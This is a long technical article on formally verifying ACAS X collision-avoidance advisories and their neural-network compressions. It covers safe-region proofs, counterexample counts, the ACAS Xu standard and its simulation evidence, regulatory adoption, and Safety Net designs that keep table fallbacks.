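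Any point in the first part can occur with any altitude, climb rate and previous advisory in the second, which gives 648,591,384,375 combinations. A computer can look up the advisory for each, but whether that advisory is safe depends on what happens next. The pilot can respond in infinitely many ways, so tracing every possible future from every state was not feasible.

The team also could not prove that an NMAC never happens. Suppose two aircraft are flying head-on at the same altitude and the ownship receives an advisory to climb. In the team's model, the pilot may take five seconds to react and then accelerate at as little as a quarter of *g* until the aircraft climbs at 1,500 ft per minute. Gaining 100 ft can take about 5.6 seconds more. If the aircraft will be within 500 ft of each other horizontally before then, neither an advisory to climb nor one to descend can guarantee separation.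 The team therefore asked whether the table chooses a provably safe advisory wherever one exists.

### Proving that an advisory is safe

The researchers modelled the encounter as a hybrid system, which combines continuous motion with separate decisions. They wrote the claim in differential dynamic logic, a language for reasoning about such systems. In simplified form it reads:

safe start → [(ACAS X keeps the advisory or issues another safe one; the pilot responds; the aircraft move)*] no NMAC

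The star means the steps in parentheses can repeat any number of times, and the square brackets mean "after every possible run", so the proof covers runs of any length. The team carried it out in KeYmaera, a theorem prover (a program that checks every step of a proof).

For each advisory, the safe region is defined as the set of states in which following the advisory, in any way it permits, never leads to an NMAC. A pilot told to climb at 1,500 ft per minute may climb faster, but only the path of a pilot who does the minimum needs to be calculated. If the intruder stays more than 100 ft below that path whenever the aircraft are close horizontally, it is also more than 100 ft below every higher path.

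The model assumes perfect sensors, an intruder that flies straight at a constant speed, and an ownship that does not turn. Under these assumptions, every encounter reduces to a head-on one. If the aircraft would pass *n* ft apart horizontally, the calculation replaces the 500 ft threshold with √(500² − n²) ft. For example, if *n* is 300, the new threshold is 400 ft.

The team wrote each region in two ways. One version refers to every future moment, which makes the proof easier. The other is a list of inequalities that a computer can check quickly. They proved that the two are equivalent, so a computer can check the inequalities instead of searching through all possible futures.

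### One safe region in numbers

*A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) describes a head-on encounter in which the table advises "do not climb". The intruder is 4,000 ft away and 600 ft above the ownship, and the two aircraft are closing at 200 ft/s. The ownship is climbing at 33 ft/s and the intruder is descending at 25 ft/s.

For an encounter of this kind, with a pilot who reacts immediately, the condition for a safe "do not climb" simplifies to

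h > d(r + 500)/c + v²/(2a) + 100

where *h* is the intruder's height above the ownship, *r* the horizontal distance, *c* the closing speed, *d* the intruder's rate of descent, *v* the ownship's rate of climb, and *a* a quarter of *g*, or about 8.05 ft/s². The first term is how far the intruder descends before the aircraft are 500 ft apart again after passing. The second is how far the ownship still climbs while levelling off. The last is the required vertical separation.

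With the figures above, the terms are 562.5, 67.6 and 100 ft, so the intruder would have to be more than 730 ft above the ownship. It is only 600 ft above, so the advisory fails the test. After 20 seconds, when the aircraft meet horizontally, the intruder has descended 500 ft and the ownship has climbed about 68 ft, leaving them 32 ft apart vertically, which is an NMAC.

With no advisory, the aircraft would have been safe. If the ownship had continued to climb at 33 ft/s, the intruder would have been 415 ft below it when they came within 500 ft of each other horizontally. An advisory to climb at 1,500 ft per minute, or 25 ft/s, would also have passed the test, with at least 275 ft of vertical separation.

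### Comparing the regions with the table

In these comparisons, a counterexample is a state in which the table's advisory fails the test but another advisory would pass.

| Table version and test | States | Counterexamples | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 12, head-on, immediate response | 4,461,600 | 32,782 | 0.7% |
| Run 13, immediate response | 648.6 billion | 15.6 billion | 2.4% |
| Run 13, response after 3 seconds | 648.6 billion | 15.2 billion | 2.3% |
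| Run 13, later corrections allowed | 648.6 billion | 32–899 million | 0.005–0.14% |

The first row comes from *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, in which Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues examined the July 2014 table. They found another 11,524 states in which no advisory was provably safe. The next two rows come from the 2015 study of run 13, a later version.

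The 2.3% and 2.4% figures may understate the disagreement. In 2016 Jeannin and colleagues limited the same test to the roughly 196 billion states with no advisory in force and again found about 15 billion counterexamples, almost 8% of the states tested.

But many of these counterexamples are harmless. When the team presented its first results, the designers objected that the test was too strict. ACAS X is designed to begin with a mild advisory, or none, and strengthen it if the danger grows. The test assumed that the pilot would follow the first advisory forever, so it rejected advisories that the system would have corrected in time.

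The researchers therefore defined an advisory as "safeable" if it is safe or if a later advisory can still make it safe. To check this, they calculate the highest and lowest paths the ownship could follow until the next advisory takes effect. They then try the strongest climb from the lowest path and the strongest descent from the highest path. If either maneuver keeps the aircraft apart, an initial advisory to climb is safeable. The rule for a descent is the mirror image.

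This test reduced the counterexamples from billions to millions, as the last row shows. The exact number depends on the delay and acceleration assumed for the pilot, and the team tried 16 combinations of these. The comparison ran for about eight days on a cluster with 480 processor cores.

These shares are not collision probabilities, because the table has more points in dangerous regions than elsewhere and the comparison gives an extremely rare encounter the same weight as a common one. The conditions are also sufficient for safety but not necessary, so an advisory can fail the test and still be safe.

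In one safeable counterexample, the intruder is 1,500 ft away and 300 ft above the ownship. The ownship is descending at 2,000 ft per minute and the intruder at 3,000. The table advises the ownship to maintain its descent. The strongest later advisory is to descend at 2,500 ft per minute, which is slower than the intruder's descent and cannot prevent an NMAC. An initial advisory to climb could have prevented one.

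Other counterexamples involve a missing alert. In one, the table gives no advisory when the intruder is 150 ft away horizontally, 1,000 ft higher and descending at 3,000 ft per minute. If the ownship's pilot starts to climb towards the intruder and the advisory to descend comes one second later, the aircraft pass 99.84 ft apart vertically, which only just counts as an NMAC.

### Limits of the comparison

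In 2016 Jeannin and colleagues described their comparison as a thorough test of the table, not a verification. The comparison covers only the points in the table. ACAS X interpolates the scores between those points, so an advisory can be best in the middle of a cell even if it is best at none of the corners. The comparison also leaves out the adjustments the software makes to the scores during flight, for example near the ground.

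Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2022), in *Formally Verified Next-generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, remove the assumption that the intruder flies straight. They treat the encounter as a game between two pilots who decide independently, and prove conditions under which the ownship can avoid an NMAC however the intruder manoeuvres, within a limit on how sharply it can do so.

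### What the developers changed

In one counterexample from 2015, a "do not climb" advisory put the ownship on a collision course. The team traced the problem mainly to inaccurate estimates of when the aircraft would meet horizontally. Jeannin and colleagues reported that the developers were improving this part of the system as a result, and that discussions of other counterexamples had already led to changes.

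The developers had found the "do not climb" fault in the worked example through simulation, independently of the formal proof, and were correcting it in a later version. They ran many of the counterexamples through the complete system as stress tests, and later advisories resolved many of those.

The team discussed three ways to build the safe regions into ACAS X. The designers could penalize unsafe advisories heavily enough to rule them out when computing the table, penalize them during flight, or have the software check the final advisory and replace it if it is unsafe. The three papers do not report whether the designers adopted any of these, and none repeats the comparison on a corrected table, so it is unclear how many of the counterexamples remained in the finished system.

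### Applying the regions to neural networks

The safe regions describe aircraft motion, so they apply equally to a table and to a network, although checking a network requires a verifier. In *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (2019), Julian, Jeannin, Kochenderfer and colleagues used Reluplex to check VCAS, the simplified vertical system, which had nine networks, one for each previous advisory. They searched for states in which a network gives an advisory that is not safeable although another advisory would be.

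Julian and colleagues first had to adapt the regions. The networks' inputs include the time until the aircraft are close horizontally but not the closing speed, so the inputs don't determine how long the aircraft will remain close. Julian and colleagues therefore assumed the worst case, in which the aircraft never separate again. Reluplex also accepts only straight boundaries, but an accelerating aircraft follows a curve. They therefore replaced the curves with line segments, which slightly enlarged the unsafe region, and divided that region into thin slices.

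This produced 42,032 queries, which took 11 hours on nine parallel threads. Reluplex found counterexamples for 3,957 of them (9.4%). In about two-thirds of these, the network advised "clear of conflict", and in at least one of those cases a collision was imminent. Julian and colleagues did not look up the same states in the VCAS table, so the fault could come from the table or from the network's training.

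Many of the other counterexamples result from a problem with the requirement itself. In some encounters, climbing is safe on one side of a certain point and descending is safe on the other, and no other advisory is safe near it. To pass, the network would have to switch between them at exactly that point, but a network that only approximates the table will almost always switch slightly before or after it. The researchers proposed checking only the states in which at least two advisories are safeable, which would leave the network some room to switch.

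*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) shows how to check the curved boundaries exactly. Its program also begins with straight approximations, and it uses nnenum to find every part of the input region where the network might violate the condition. Within each part the network is a linear formula, so an SMT solver can combine it with the original curved condition and discard false alarms. If no violation remains, the proof about the aircraft carries over to the network, again with no time limit.

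They applied the original safe regions to the eight VCAS networks used when an advisory is already in force, assuming the intruder is in level flight.

| Advisory in force | Result | Regions with violations | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | | 0.35 |
| Do not descend | Safe | | 0.28 |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 49,428 | 5.45 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 34,658 | 5.18 |
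| Strengthened descent, 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 5,360 | 4.05 |
| Strengthened climb, 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 11,323 | 4.89 |
| Strengthened descent, 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 5,259 | 3.66 |
| Strengthened climb, 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 7,846 | 4.45 |

In one violation, the ownship is following an advisory to climb when the network's output changes to a descent advisory, and a near mid-air collision (NMAC) occurs six seconds later. Some of the other violations may be less serious, because the original regions do not allow for later corrections.

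The two positive results are also limited in scope. Teuber and colleagues left out "clear of conflict", the advisory that accounted for most of the counterexamples in 2019. When they allowed the intruder to climb or descend, even a partial search found violations in both networks they had proved safe for level flight.

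## What was standardized, and on what evidence

The ACAS Xa tables that Jeannin and colleagues checked were drafts. RTCA and EUROCAE published the finished logic for airliners in 2018 and the logic for unmanned aircraft in December 2020.

### What the Xu standard contains

EUROCAE's *Minimum Operational Performance Standards for Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xu (ACAS Xu)* (2020), numbered ED-275, has 1,810 pages. RTCA published the American edition, DO-386, on 17 December 2020.

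The standard covers much more than the turn advisories in the benchmark networks. An unmanned aircraft has no pilot on board to look out for traffic, so it needs a "detect and avoid" system. The system keeps the aircraft well clear of others through early changes of course and, if that fails, issues last-resort advisories to prevent a collision. ACAS Xu does both, but only in en route airspace, not in the area around an airport.

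Volume I of the standard sets out performance requirements and bench tests. Volume II, 764 pages long, contains the algorithms in the programming language Julia. One module tracks nearby aircraft. Another identifies threats and chooses advisories, with one part for climbs and descents and another for turns. Networks like those in the benchmark would replace only the tables for turns.

In Volume II, EUROCAE does not explain how the developers optimized the lookup tables and refers readers to another document. Manufacturers therefore use the finished scores and do not have to solve the Markov decision process again.

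Boniol and colleagues describe the horizontal tables they studied as the certified ones. The five tables hold about 2.2 billion scores, almost four times as many as the reduced prototype table of 2016. Each takes up 944 MB, for a total of 4.7 GB, or just over two bytes per score. The tables have ten values of τ instead of nine, so dividing the task among small networks as before would take 50 networks.

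### Whether a manufacturer may use something else

The standard for ACAS Xa, RTCA's *Minimum Operational Performance Standards for Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X)* (DO-385, 2018), lets a manufacturer obtain a waiver from requirements that only reflect how the developers built their own version. The manufacturer must provide evidence of "equivalent system performance for an alternative method of implementation" and may not depart from the rules that allow the systems on different aircraft to work together. A neural network could, in principle, qualify as an alternative method.

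The introduction to ED-275 repeats much of the same text but omits this waiver. It describes ACAS Xu as specified "at the prescriptive algorithm level". Manufacturers may choose their own programming language and hardware, as long as the equipment produces the intended output. This seems to allow a compressed table that returns exactly the same scores, but probably not a network that only approximates them.

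An appendix to the standard lists four permitted modifications. A manufacturer may change the altitude below which the system stops issuing advisories (normally 1,000 ft), allow for wind when calculating turns, or let the crew mark an aircraft for special treatment. It may also make the system more or less sensitive by stretching or shrinking the geometry of an encounter, which leaves the tables unchanged. The list does not include replacing the tables. The standard's tests do not cover any of these modifications, so a manufacturer that adopts one has to make its own safety case.

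To show that equipment conforms, a manufacturer runs about 2,600 simulated encounters, called the Test Suite, and compares the results with the expected outputs. RTCA (2020) describes the suite in the minutes of the meeting that approved the standard. Half of the encounters test whether the tracker recognizes when reports from different sensors concern the same aircraft. Others test particular functions or make sure every branch of the program runs. The expected outputs include files of costs as well as advisories, and the suite includes tolerances for the comparison.

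A network might fail such a comparison even where its advisory was right, because its costs would differ. It might also pass and still be wrong in other states, since 2,600 encounters can reach only a small fraction of the 449 million in the horizontal tables.

### The evidence for ACAS Xu

By the time the committee met on 9 September 2020, reviewers had submitted 892 comments on the draft, 101 of them high priority. None was a "non-concur", the category for a formal objection. Reviewers who ran the algorithms in a language other than Julia found precision errors in a function that handles angles. The developers also corrected a fault in how the software reads the table that coordinates turns between two aircraft.

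Most of the evidence came from simulation. The developers compared ACAS Xu with TCAS II alone and with TCAS II running together with DAIDALUS, NASA's detect-and-avoid software. The table gives the main stress tests, which deliberately use difficult encounters, so the results do not show how often an NMAC would occur in real traffic.

| Test | Encounters | Result for ACAS Xu |
|---|---|---|
| Different turn rates and pilot delays | 300 million per graph | Remained effective as the aircraft's ability to manoeuvre varied |
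| Difficult two-aircraft geometries | 13 horizontal and 10 vertical classes | Fewer NMACs than the other systems in most classes |
| Coordinated turns by two equipped aircraft | 13 horizontal classes | 45.6% fewer NMACs than without coordination |
| Several aircraft converging in a star pattern | Two sets of 250,000 | Far fewer NMACs than TCAS II |
| Crossing paths with limited ability to climb | 100,000 | As many NMACs as TCAS II or fewer |

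In two of the 13 horizontal classes, coordination made the results worse, by 15.9% on average. In one of these classes, the NMACs occurred mostly at airspeeds below about 100 ft/s, which the engineers considered unrealistically slow. Several of the collisions that Bak and Tran found with the benchmark networks also involved a slow ownship, at 111 to 140 ft/s. The standardized logic may therefore also perform poorly at low speed, although the coordination tests involved two equipped aircraft and Bak and Tran's encounters involved only one.

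In another set of encounters, modelled on the dense traffic around Los Angeles, ACAS Xu did better than the systems it was compared with but could not resolve every encounter.

Charles Leeper of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory told the committee that, in one study, ACAS Xu issued alerts calling for an early change of course about eight times as often as TCAS issued its advisories. He warned against comparing the two directly because they have different purposes.

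Flight tests also provided evidence. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *FAA, Industry, and Academia Partner on Flight Tests of Sense-and-Avoid Avionics System* reports that Northrop Grumman led a series at Mojave, California. Such tests can show whether the sensors, tracker and aircraft work together, but no test programme could fly enough encounters to measure the rate of a rare event such as a near mid-air collision (NMAC).

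Lincoln Laboratory and the Applied Physics Laboratory developed the algorithms, and their engineers also presented most of the test results. The committee provided some outside scrutiny, because it included equipment manufacturers, a pilots' union and EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organization. It approved the standard without objection.

### Thirty billion flight hours

The European study of ACAS Xa shows in more detail how engineers test a collision-avoidance system by simulation. For EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022), engineers simulated close encounters equivalent to about thirty billion flight hours. No aircraft flew those hours. The engineers started from 12 million flight hours of radar recordings, mostly from 2015 and 2016, and worked in four steps:

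1. They extracted the close encounters and, where the recordings showed that TCAS had issued an advisory, removed its effect on the flight path. Otherwise the simulation would have started with aircraft that were already avoiding each other.
2. They fitted a statistical model to the encounters, including variables such as the class of aircraft and the vertical distance between them.
3. They generated new encounters from the model, each running from about a minute before the closest approach to about ten seconds after it.
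4. They ran the encounters once with ACAS Xa and once with TCAS II, using a standard model of how pilots respond.

For the safety measurements, they generated only encounters in which the aircraft pass within 500 ft of each other horizontally. This saves a lot of computing, because most flight hours contain no such encounter. The shortcut works because climbs and descents hardly change the horizontal distance between the aircraft. It would be unsafe for ACAS Xu, because a turn can bring together two aircraft that would otherwise pass far apart, as in the tail chase that Bak and Tran found.

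ACAS Xa provided 16–24% more safety benefit than TCAS II when pilots followed their advisories, and about 47% more when one pilot did not. It also issued about 60% fewer advisories.

TCAS II was more effective than ACAS Xa between 5,000 and 13,500 ft when both aircraft had a collision-avoidance system, although EUROCONTROL calls this difference much smaller than the overall gain from ACAS Xa. TCAS II also issued an advisory in 97% of very close encounters, compared with 85% for ACAS Xa. The missing advisories were all in encounters where the aircraft converged very slowly, and the simulations showed no loss of safety without them.

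EUROCONTROL also counted the NMACs that each system failed to prevent separately from those it caused. This partly answers Bak and Tran's complaint that the usual measure hides collisions caused by the system. The report illustrates one such NMAC, which ACAS Xa causes while one aircraft follows another in a climb or descent. EUROCONTROL accepted such cases because the total risk was lower.

The thirty billion simulated hours are weaker evidence than the same number of recorded hours would be, because the model produced the equivalent of about 2,500 hours for every hour of recorded flight. Simulating more hours reduces random error, but it cannot reveal a kind of encounter that is missing from both the recordings and the model. The engineers also missed their target of 95% confidence on some measures because they lacked the resources for more simulations. EUROCONTROL recommended accepting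 ACAS Xa and monitoring it in service, partly to catch risks that the simulated encounters did not contain.

When the committee reviewed a revision of the ACAS Xa standard in March 2023, the developers could not reproduce some of their earlier TCAS simulation results exactly. The minutes list possible causes, including a new version of MATLAB, new processors and a new operating system (RTCA, 2023). The committee approved the revision after the developers found only minimal differences in safety between the old and new versions of ACAS Xa.

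### Standardized, approved, in service

In the United States, the FAA normally adopts a published standard in a technical standard order, and a manufacturer then applies for approval of a particular product. The standard itself does not authorize anyone to install the equipment. Operating rules determine which aircraft may or must carry it.

ACAS Xa has gone furthest toward adoption. Its technical standard order took effect in February 2020, but as of September 2023 nobody had applied for certification, according to Maggard's FAA presentation *Collision Avoidance Systems* (2023). The FAA now lists ACAS Xa among the systems it permits in US airspace. The European Union followed in March 2025, when the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/343* (2025) took effect. Airlines there may use either ACAS Xa or the current version of TCAS II, and FlightGlobal reports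 that ACAS Xa will not be mandatory.

ACAS Xu has a published standard, but how it will enter service is less clear. In 2023, Maggard listed it among the variants still in development. EASA, the European aviation safety agency, described ACAS Xa as the only variant shown to be equivalent to TCAS II in European airspace. The European requirement to carry a collision-avoidance system also does not apply to unmanned aircraft.

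A European assessment presented to the committee in 2023 found ACAS Xu safer than TCAS II on a remotely piloted aircraft. But 85% of its alerts to remain well clear came when the aircraft were still farther apart than air traffic controllers require. The assessment called for further analysis of factors including wind and aircraft that circle in one place.

| | Standard | Regulatory position | Known use by late 2026 |
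|---|---|---|---|
| Xa | DO-385, 2018; revised 2023 | Permitted in the US and the EU | Permitted on airliners; number equipped unclear |
| Xu | DO-386, 2020 | No general approval found | Flight tests |
| sXu | DO-396, 2022 | No general approval found | No confirmed operational use |

No public source appears to identify an aircraft that uses ACAS Xu in normal operations. ACAS X was still being tested on remotely piloted aircraft in 2026, according to *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Pave the Way for Next Gen Collision Avoidance* (Ishara, 2026).

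Some commentators confuse the variants. In *ACAS X Is Already in the Cockpit*, Bianco writes that ACAS Xa has flown on commercial aircraft for years and that modern versions compress its tables with neural networks. But no one had applied for certification by September 2023, and the article names no approved product that contains a network. The verification studies it mentions concern ACAS Xu, and most such studies used networks that came from the early prototype table.

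### Whether the tables fit

Christensen and colleagues write that ACAS X cannot run on current avionics. They compare the 4 GiB or more of memory they say it needs with the 512 MB in one flight management computer. This fairly describes the problem with ACAS Xu's horizontal tables, which take up about nine times that computer's memory. It does not apply to ACAS Xa, which has no horizontal tables.

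The scores for ACAS Xa cover far fewer states than those for ACAS Xu. The version that Jeannin and colleagues studied in 2015 had 38 million points in its score table, compared with 449 million in the horizontal tables of ACAS Xu. The developers had also compressed the Xa table enough to fit in memory, so the approval of ACAS Xa is consistent with the memory problem of ACAS Xu.

The flight management computer is also a doubtful basis for comparison. Airliners normally run TCAS on a separate computer, and EUROCAE lets the manufacturer decide which units make up the ACAS Xu equipment. A manufacturer could therefore supply a new unit with more memory, although certifying one takes time and money.

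Christensen and colleagues also estimate that covering the full range of conditions in the standard would take about 1.2 billion states for each combination of previous advisory and τ, assuming a grid as fine as that of the simplified HCAS system. The tables that Boniol and colleagues studied have a coarser grid, with about 9 million states per combination, so the estimate overstates their size by a factor of more than 130.

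The committee standardized tables even though storage remains a problem on small computers. Boniol and colleagues could not load the original tables onto any of the four embedded boards they tested. At 4.7 GB, the horizontal tables are about 39 times the 120 MB that Julian and colleagues suggested as a target in 2018. The developers evidently decided they could exceed that target, or that manufacturers could deal with the size later.

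### Why the standard has no neural networks

No public document appears to explain why the developers kept the tables, so any explanation is an inference. The minutes from 2020 and 2023 do not mention neural networks, but the developers knew about them. Michael Owen and Jessica Lopez had both helped carry out the compression experiments. At a 2020 meeting, Owen presented some of the stress tests, and a colleague thanked Lopez for her work on testing the tracker.

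The standard most likely uses tables rather than networks because tables are easier to certify. It requires manufacturers to follow DO-178C, the usual rules for aircraft software, which require developers to trace their code to written requirements and test it against them. Developers can check every score stored in a table against the reference copy, but the weights of a network have no such reference. In 2020, regulators also had no established method for approving a learned function in a system this critical. For ACAS Xa, the FAA classes a missing or incorrect advisory as hazardous, the second most serious category, and requires the second-strictest level of software development.

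Late changes may also have been a reason to use tables. Shortly before approval, the developers were still tuning the adjustments that the software makes to its costs during flight. Those changes affected climbs and descents, but the horizontal logic has similar adjustments. Julian and colleagues had found that their networks worked properly only when the adjustments were included in training, so each later change might have required training and testing new networks. With a table, the developers could change an adjustment without changing the stored scores.

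Finally, the networks had little advantage over the table besides their smaller size. In the later of the two simulation studies, using them led to about as many near mid-air collisions as using the table. If manufacturers could provide enough memory for the table, the committee had little reason to accept a less familiar technology and the extra work of certifying it.

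## Correcting the network with pieces of the table

Because the standard specifies the tables, a manufacturer using a network would have to show that it gives the same advice as the tables. Proving that it satisfies the ten properties Katz and colleagues tested would not be enough. *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (2021) adjusts the outputs of the 45 benchmark networks so that each one satisfies every property that applies to it. But the later tables violate several of those properties, so a network that satisfies them all may have to disagree with the table.

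Boniol and colleagues measured how often five of the benchmark networks, one for each previous advisory, agreed with the standardized table. Where the table advises clear of conflict, the networks gave the same advice 92–99% of the time, but where it advises a turn, they agreed only 57–70% of the time. Some of this disagreement probably comes from changes to the table, since the networks learned from the 2016 prototype. Julian and colleagues had measured 90–94% agreement on turns between their first network and the table it was trained on.

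### A first comparison, for small drones

In *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance* (2020), Irfan, Julian and colleagues checked networks against a table over whole regions of the state space. They trained 50 networks on an early table for ACAS sXu, the version for small drones. The networks take up 792 kB, compared with about 2 GB for the table, and give the same best advisory as the table in 94.4% of its states.

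The team grouped neighbouring grid points with the same advisory into boxes, about 76,000 per network. They then used a verifier to check whether the network gives that advisory everywhere in each box. If it did not, they split the box and checked the pieces, down to 5% of each variable's range. They used these checks to calculate the share of the tested volume in which each network provably agrees with the table.

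The median share was 99.66%. For 41 of the 45 networks tested it was above 95%, but for one it was only 67%, and every network had some counterexamples. (The team left out five networks for which the table always advises clear of conflict.)

The tests left much undecided. They covered a random sample of about 1% of the boxes, 36,375 in all, and the boxes leave gaps wherever the advisory changes from one grid point to the next. A network is most likely to differ from the table near these boundaries between advisories.

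Irfan and colleagues also tried to prove closed-loop safety, using the forward method from the HCAS study. They fixed the speeds at 186 ft/s for the ownship and 142 ft/s for the intruder. A division into 6.9 million cells was too coarse to settle the question, but the proof succeeded with 34.6 million cells. They then ran the same analysis on the table. The results below give the horizontal separation the method could guarantee.

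| Start of the encounter | Variation in turn rate | Table | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different altitudes | None | 781 ft | 1,000 ft |
| Different altitudes | 0.1 degrees per second | 410 ft | 819 ft |
| Different altitudes | 0.2 degrees per second | 280 ft | 475 ft |
| Same altitude | None | 2,756 ft | 2,601 ft |
| Same altitude | 0.3 degrees per second | 541 ft | 993 ft |
| Same altitude | 0.5 degrees per second | 460 ft | 820 ft |

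A figure below 500 ft means that the method could not rule out an NMAC, possibly because it over-approximates. Whenever the team could prove the table safe, they could also prove the networks safe. So there is no sign, at this one pair of speeds, that compression made the system more dangerous.

In this comparison, the networks could be proved safe under more conditions than the table, although they disagreed with it in 5.6% of states. If the table is the specification, each of those disagreements counts as an error, even where the network's advice is better.

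### How a Safety Net works

Damour, de Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, proposed keeping the parts of the table that the network gets wrong. They call this design a Safety Net. Engineers build it before the flight in four steps:

1. They divide the input space into boxes along the table's grid, so that every corner of a box is a grid point.
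2. For each box, they list the advisories that the table gives at the corners.
3. They use a verifier to check that the network gives only advisories from that list anywhere in the box.
4. If the check fails, they store the box and the table's entries for it.

During flight, the software checks whether the current state lies in a stored box. If it does, the software uses the table's entries. Otherwise it runs the network.

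The condition in step 3 is

advisories of the network in the box ⊆ advisories of the table at the corners

where ⊆ means that everything on the left also appears on the right. If the table advises weak left at all the corners, the network must advise weak left throughout the box. If some corners have weak left and others clear of conflict, the network may give either one anywhere in the box.

In the 2021 study, the table gave a single advisory in 87% of boxes. In the other 13%, the network can change from one advisory to another earlier or later than the table would, so Damour and colleagues go too far when they describe the combined system's outputs as exactly the same as the table's. Allowing this difference is useful because a network can hardly reproduce the boundary between advisories exactly.

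A more serious limitation is that the condition covers only the best advisory. ACAS Xu combines the scores of several possible states and intruders, so a network that ranks the best advisory first in each state can still produce a final advisory that differs from the table's if its scores are inaccurate. The proof therefore applies only to one intruder whose position and speed are known exactly.

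### Training for agreement

Developers normally test a network on data it did not see in training. Damour and colleagues used the whole table for both training and testing, because the network only has to reproduce a finite set of known values. They encouraged overfitting, in which a network memorizes its training data, although this is usually a fault.

Two features of the table were hard to learn. Within about 5,000 ft, some costs jump from 0 to 15,000 over a short distance. When a turn is in force, the table adds 4,000 to the cost of the clear-of-conflict advisory in certain regions. This addition is probably the same sharp-edged penalty that Julian and colleagues removed from their training data.

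A network can have a high overall agreement rate and still make errors close to the intruder. Beyond 10,000 ft, the table's advisory is clear of conflict in 95% of states, so a network can do well there by almost always giving that advisory. Within 5,000 ft, the table's advisory is clear of conflict in only 15% of states, strong left in 38% and strong right in 36%. The networks' accuracy fell as the range decreased, partly because the costs of different advisories are nearly equal at very short range.

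### What the proofs covered

The 2021 study covered only τ = 0, with the ownship at 438 ft/s and the intruder at 414 ft/s. Damour and colleagues chose these speeds because they are usually the worst case and because the table gives similar advice at lower speeds. Fixing these values left three variables (range, bearing and relative heading) and 304,000 boxes across the five previous advisories.

A fast, approximate verifier took about 15 minutes to go through the boxes. Slower, exact verifiers then took another two to three days on the boxes it could not decide. Christensen and colleagues report that the two new network designs they selected agreed with the table in 95.4% and 95.8% of states.

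If the speeds can vary, each has 11 intervals, and the number of boxes rises by a factor of 121 to 36.8 million. (The 2021 paper gives 36,784 million, which must be a slip.) *CertifAI* (2023), a presentation by ANITI, a research institute in Toulouse, reports results for both cases.

| Networks | Boxes proved, fixed speeds | Time | Boxes proved, varying speeds | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the Reluplex study | 84% | 5 days | | More than a year |
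| Trained on adversarial examples | 94% | 17 hours | 93.4% | 29 days |
| Trained with deel-lip | 92% | 26 minutes | 92.9% | 3 days |

The deel-lip software library limits how quickly a network's output can change as its input changes, which probably made the networks built with it easier to verify. They needed slightly more stored boxes than the networks trained on adversarial examples, which are inputs chosen to provoke errors. But verifying the deel-lip networks was about ten times faster when speeds varied and almost 40 times faster when speeds were fixed.

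Even the second case covers only τ = 0. The standard's tables have ten values of τ, so a complete Safety Net would involve about 368 million boxes. At the speed of the deel-lip networks, verifying the boxes would take about a month, which is feasible for a system whose tables rarely change.

### How much memory it needs

Later papers give very different sizes for a Safety Net. Christensen and colleagues give 122 to 218 MB for the networks in the 2021 study and only 39 to 162 kB for the stored boxes. Boniol and colleagues give at least 65 MB for each of the five tables. They take that figure from the 2023 doctoral thesis of Arthur Clavière, who held one of the table's variables fixed.

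The 2021 paper's network sizes cannot be right for the designs it describes. One design has six hidden layers of 50 units, like the benchmark networks, and 45 networks of that size need only 2.4 MB. The other, supposedly larger, has hidden layers of 128, 64, 32 and 16 units, which give it 11,717 parameters, fewer than the first design's 13,305. The paper also gives 150 MB for the benchmark networks, so it seems to overstate network sizes throughout.

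The number of stored boxes gives a better estimate. With fixed speeds, each box has a lower and an upper limit for each of three variables, which takes 24 bytes at four bytes per number. In the ANITI results, between 18,000 and 49,000 boxes failed, and their limits would take up 0.4 to 1.2 MB. With varying speeds, a box has five variables and needs 40 bytes. About 2.4 million boxes failed for the adversarially trained networks, and their limits would take up 97 MB. The table's entries for the boxes would need additional space.

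A Safety Net with the scope of the 2021 study should therefore need a few megabytes. The 65 MB figure is plausible for one that covers all speeds at a single τ. For all ten values of τ, the limits alone could approach 1 GB, twice the memory of the flight management computer that Christensen and colleagues use for comparison. Because the boxes lie on a fixed grid, the software could instead identify each one by a four-byte number, which would take considerably less memory.

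### The German study of HCAS and VCAS

Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center published the first open-source Safety Nets in 2026. They used two simplified systems whose tables are public, HCAS for turns and VCAS for climbs and descents.

They wanted to find the network design that minimizes the combined size of the networks and the store. They compared three activation functions, four depths from 2 to 7 hidden layers, five layer widths from 25 to 200 units, and two training targets (the scores or only the best advisory). They trained each of the 120 combinations five times per network.

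Networks with 3 to 5 hidden layers of 50 to 100 units worked best. Wider networks gave less consistent results, and deeper ones made more errors. ReLU did better than the newer activation functions LeakyReLU and GELU, perhaps because its sharp corners suit a table whose advice changes abruptly. For small networks, training only on the best advisory cut the number of states in the store at least tenfold. Damour and colleagues had found the opposite, but they had tried that approach with only one design.

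| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| States in the table | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Hidden layers and units | 3 × 100 | 5 × 100 |
| States the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the store | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

(One MiB is about 1.05 MB.) The store makes up almost all of the VCAS Safety Net. In the comparison of designs, the median VCAS network left a much smaller share of states to the store than the median HCAS network did, yet the final VCAS store holds a larger share than the final HCAS store. The final figures are averages rather than medians, so one or two poor networks among the nine could explain the reversal.

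Christensen and colleagues suspect that the HCAS networks have trouble where an angle jumps from 180 to −180 degrees. Bak and Tran had blamed such a jump for one of the collisions they found. Replacing each angle with its sine and cosine would remove the jump, but Christensen and colleagues left this for later.

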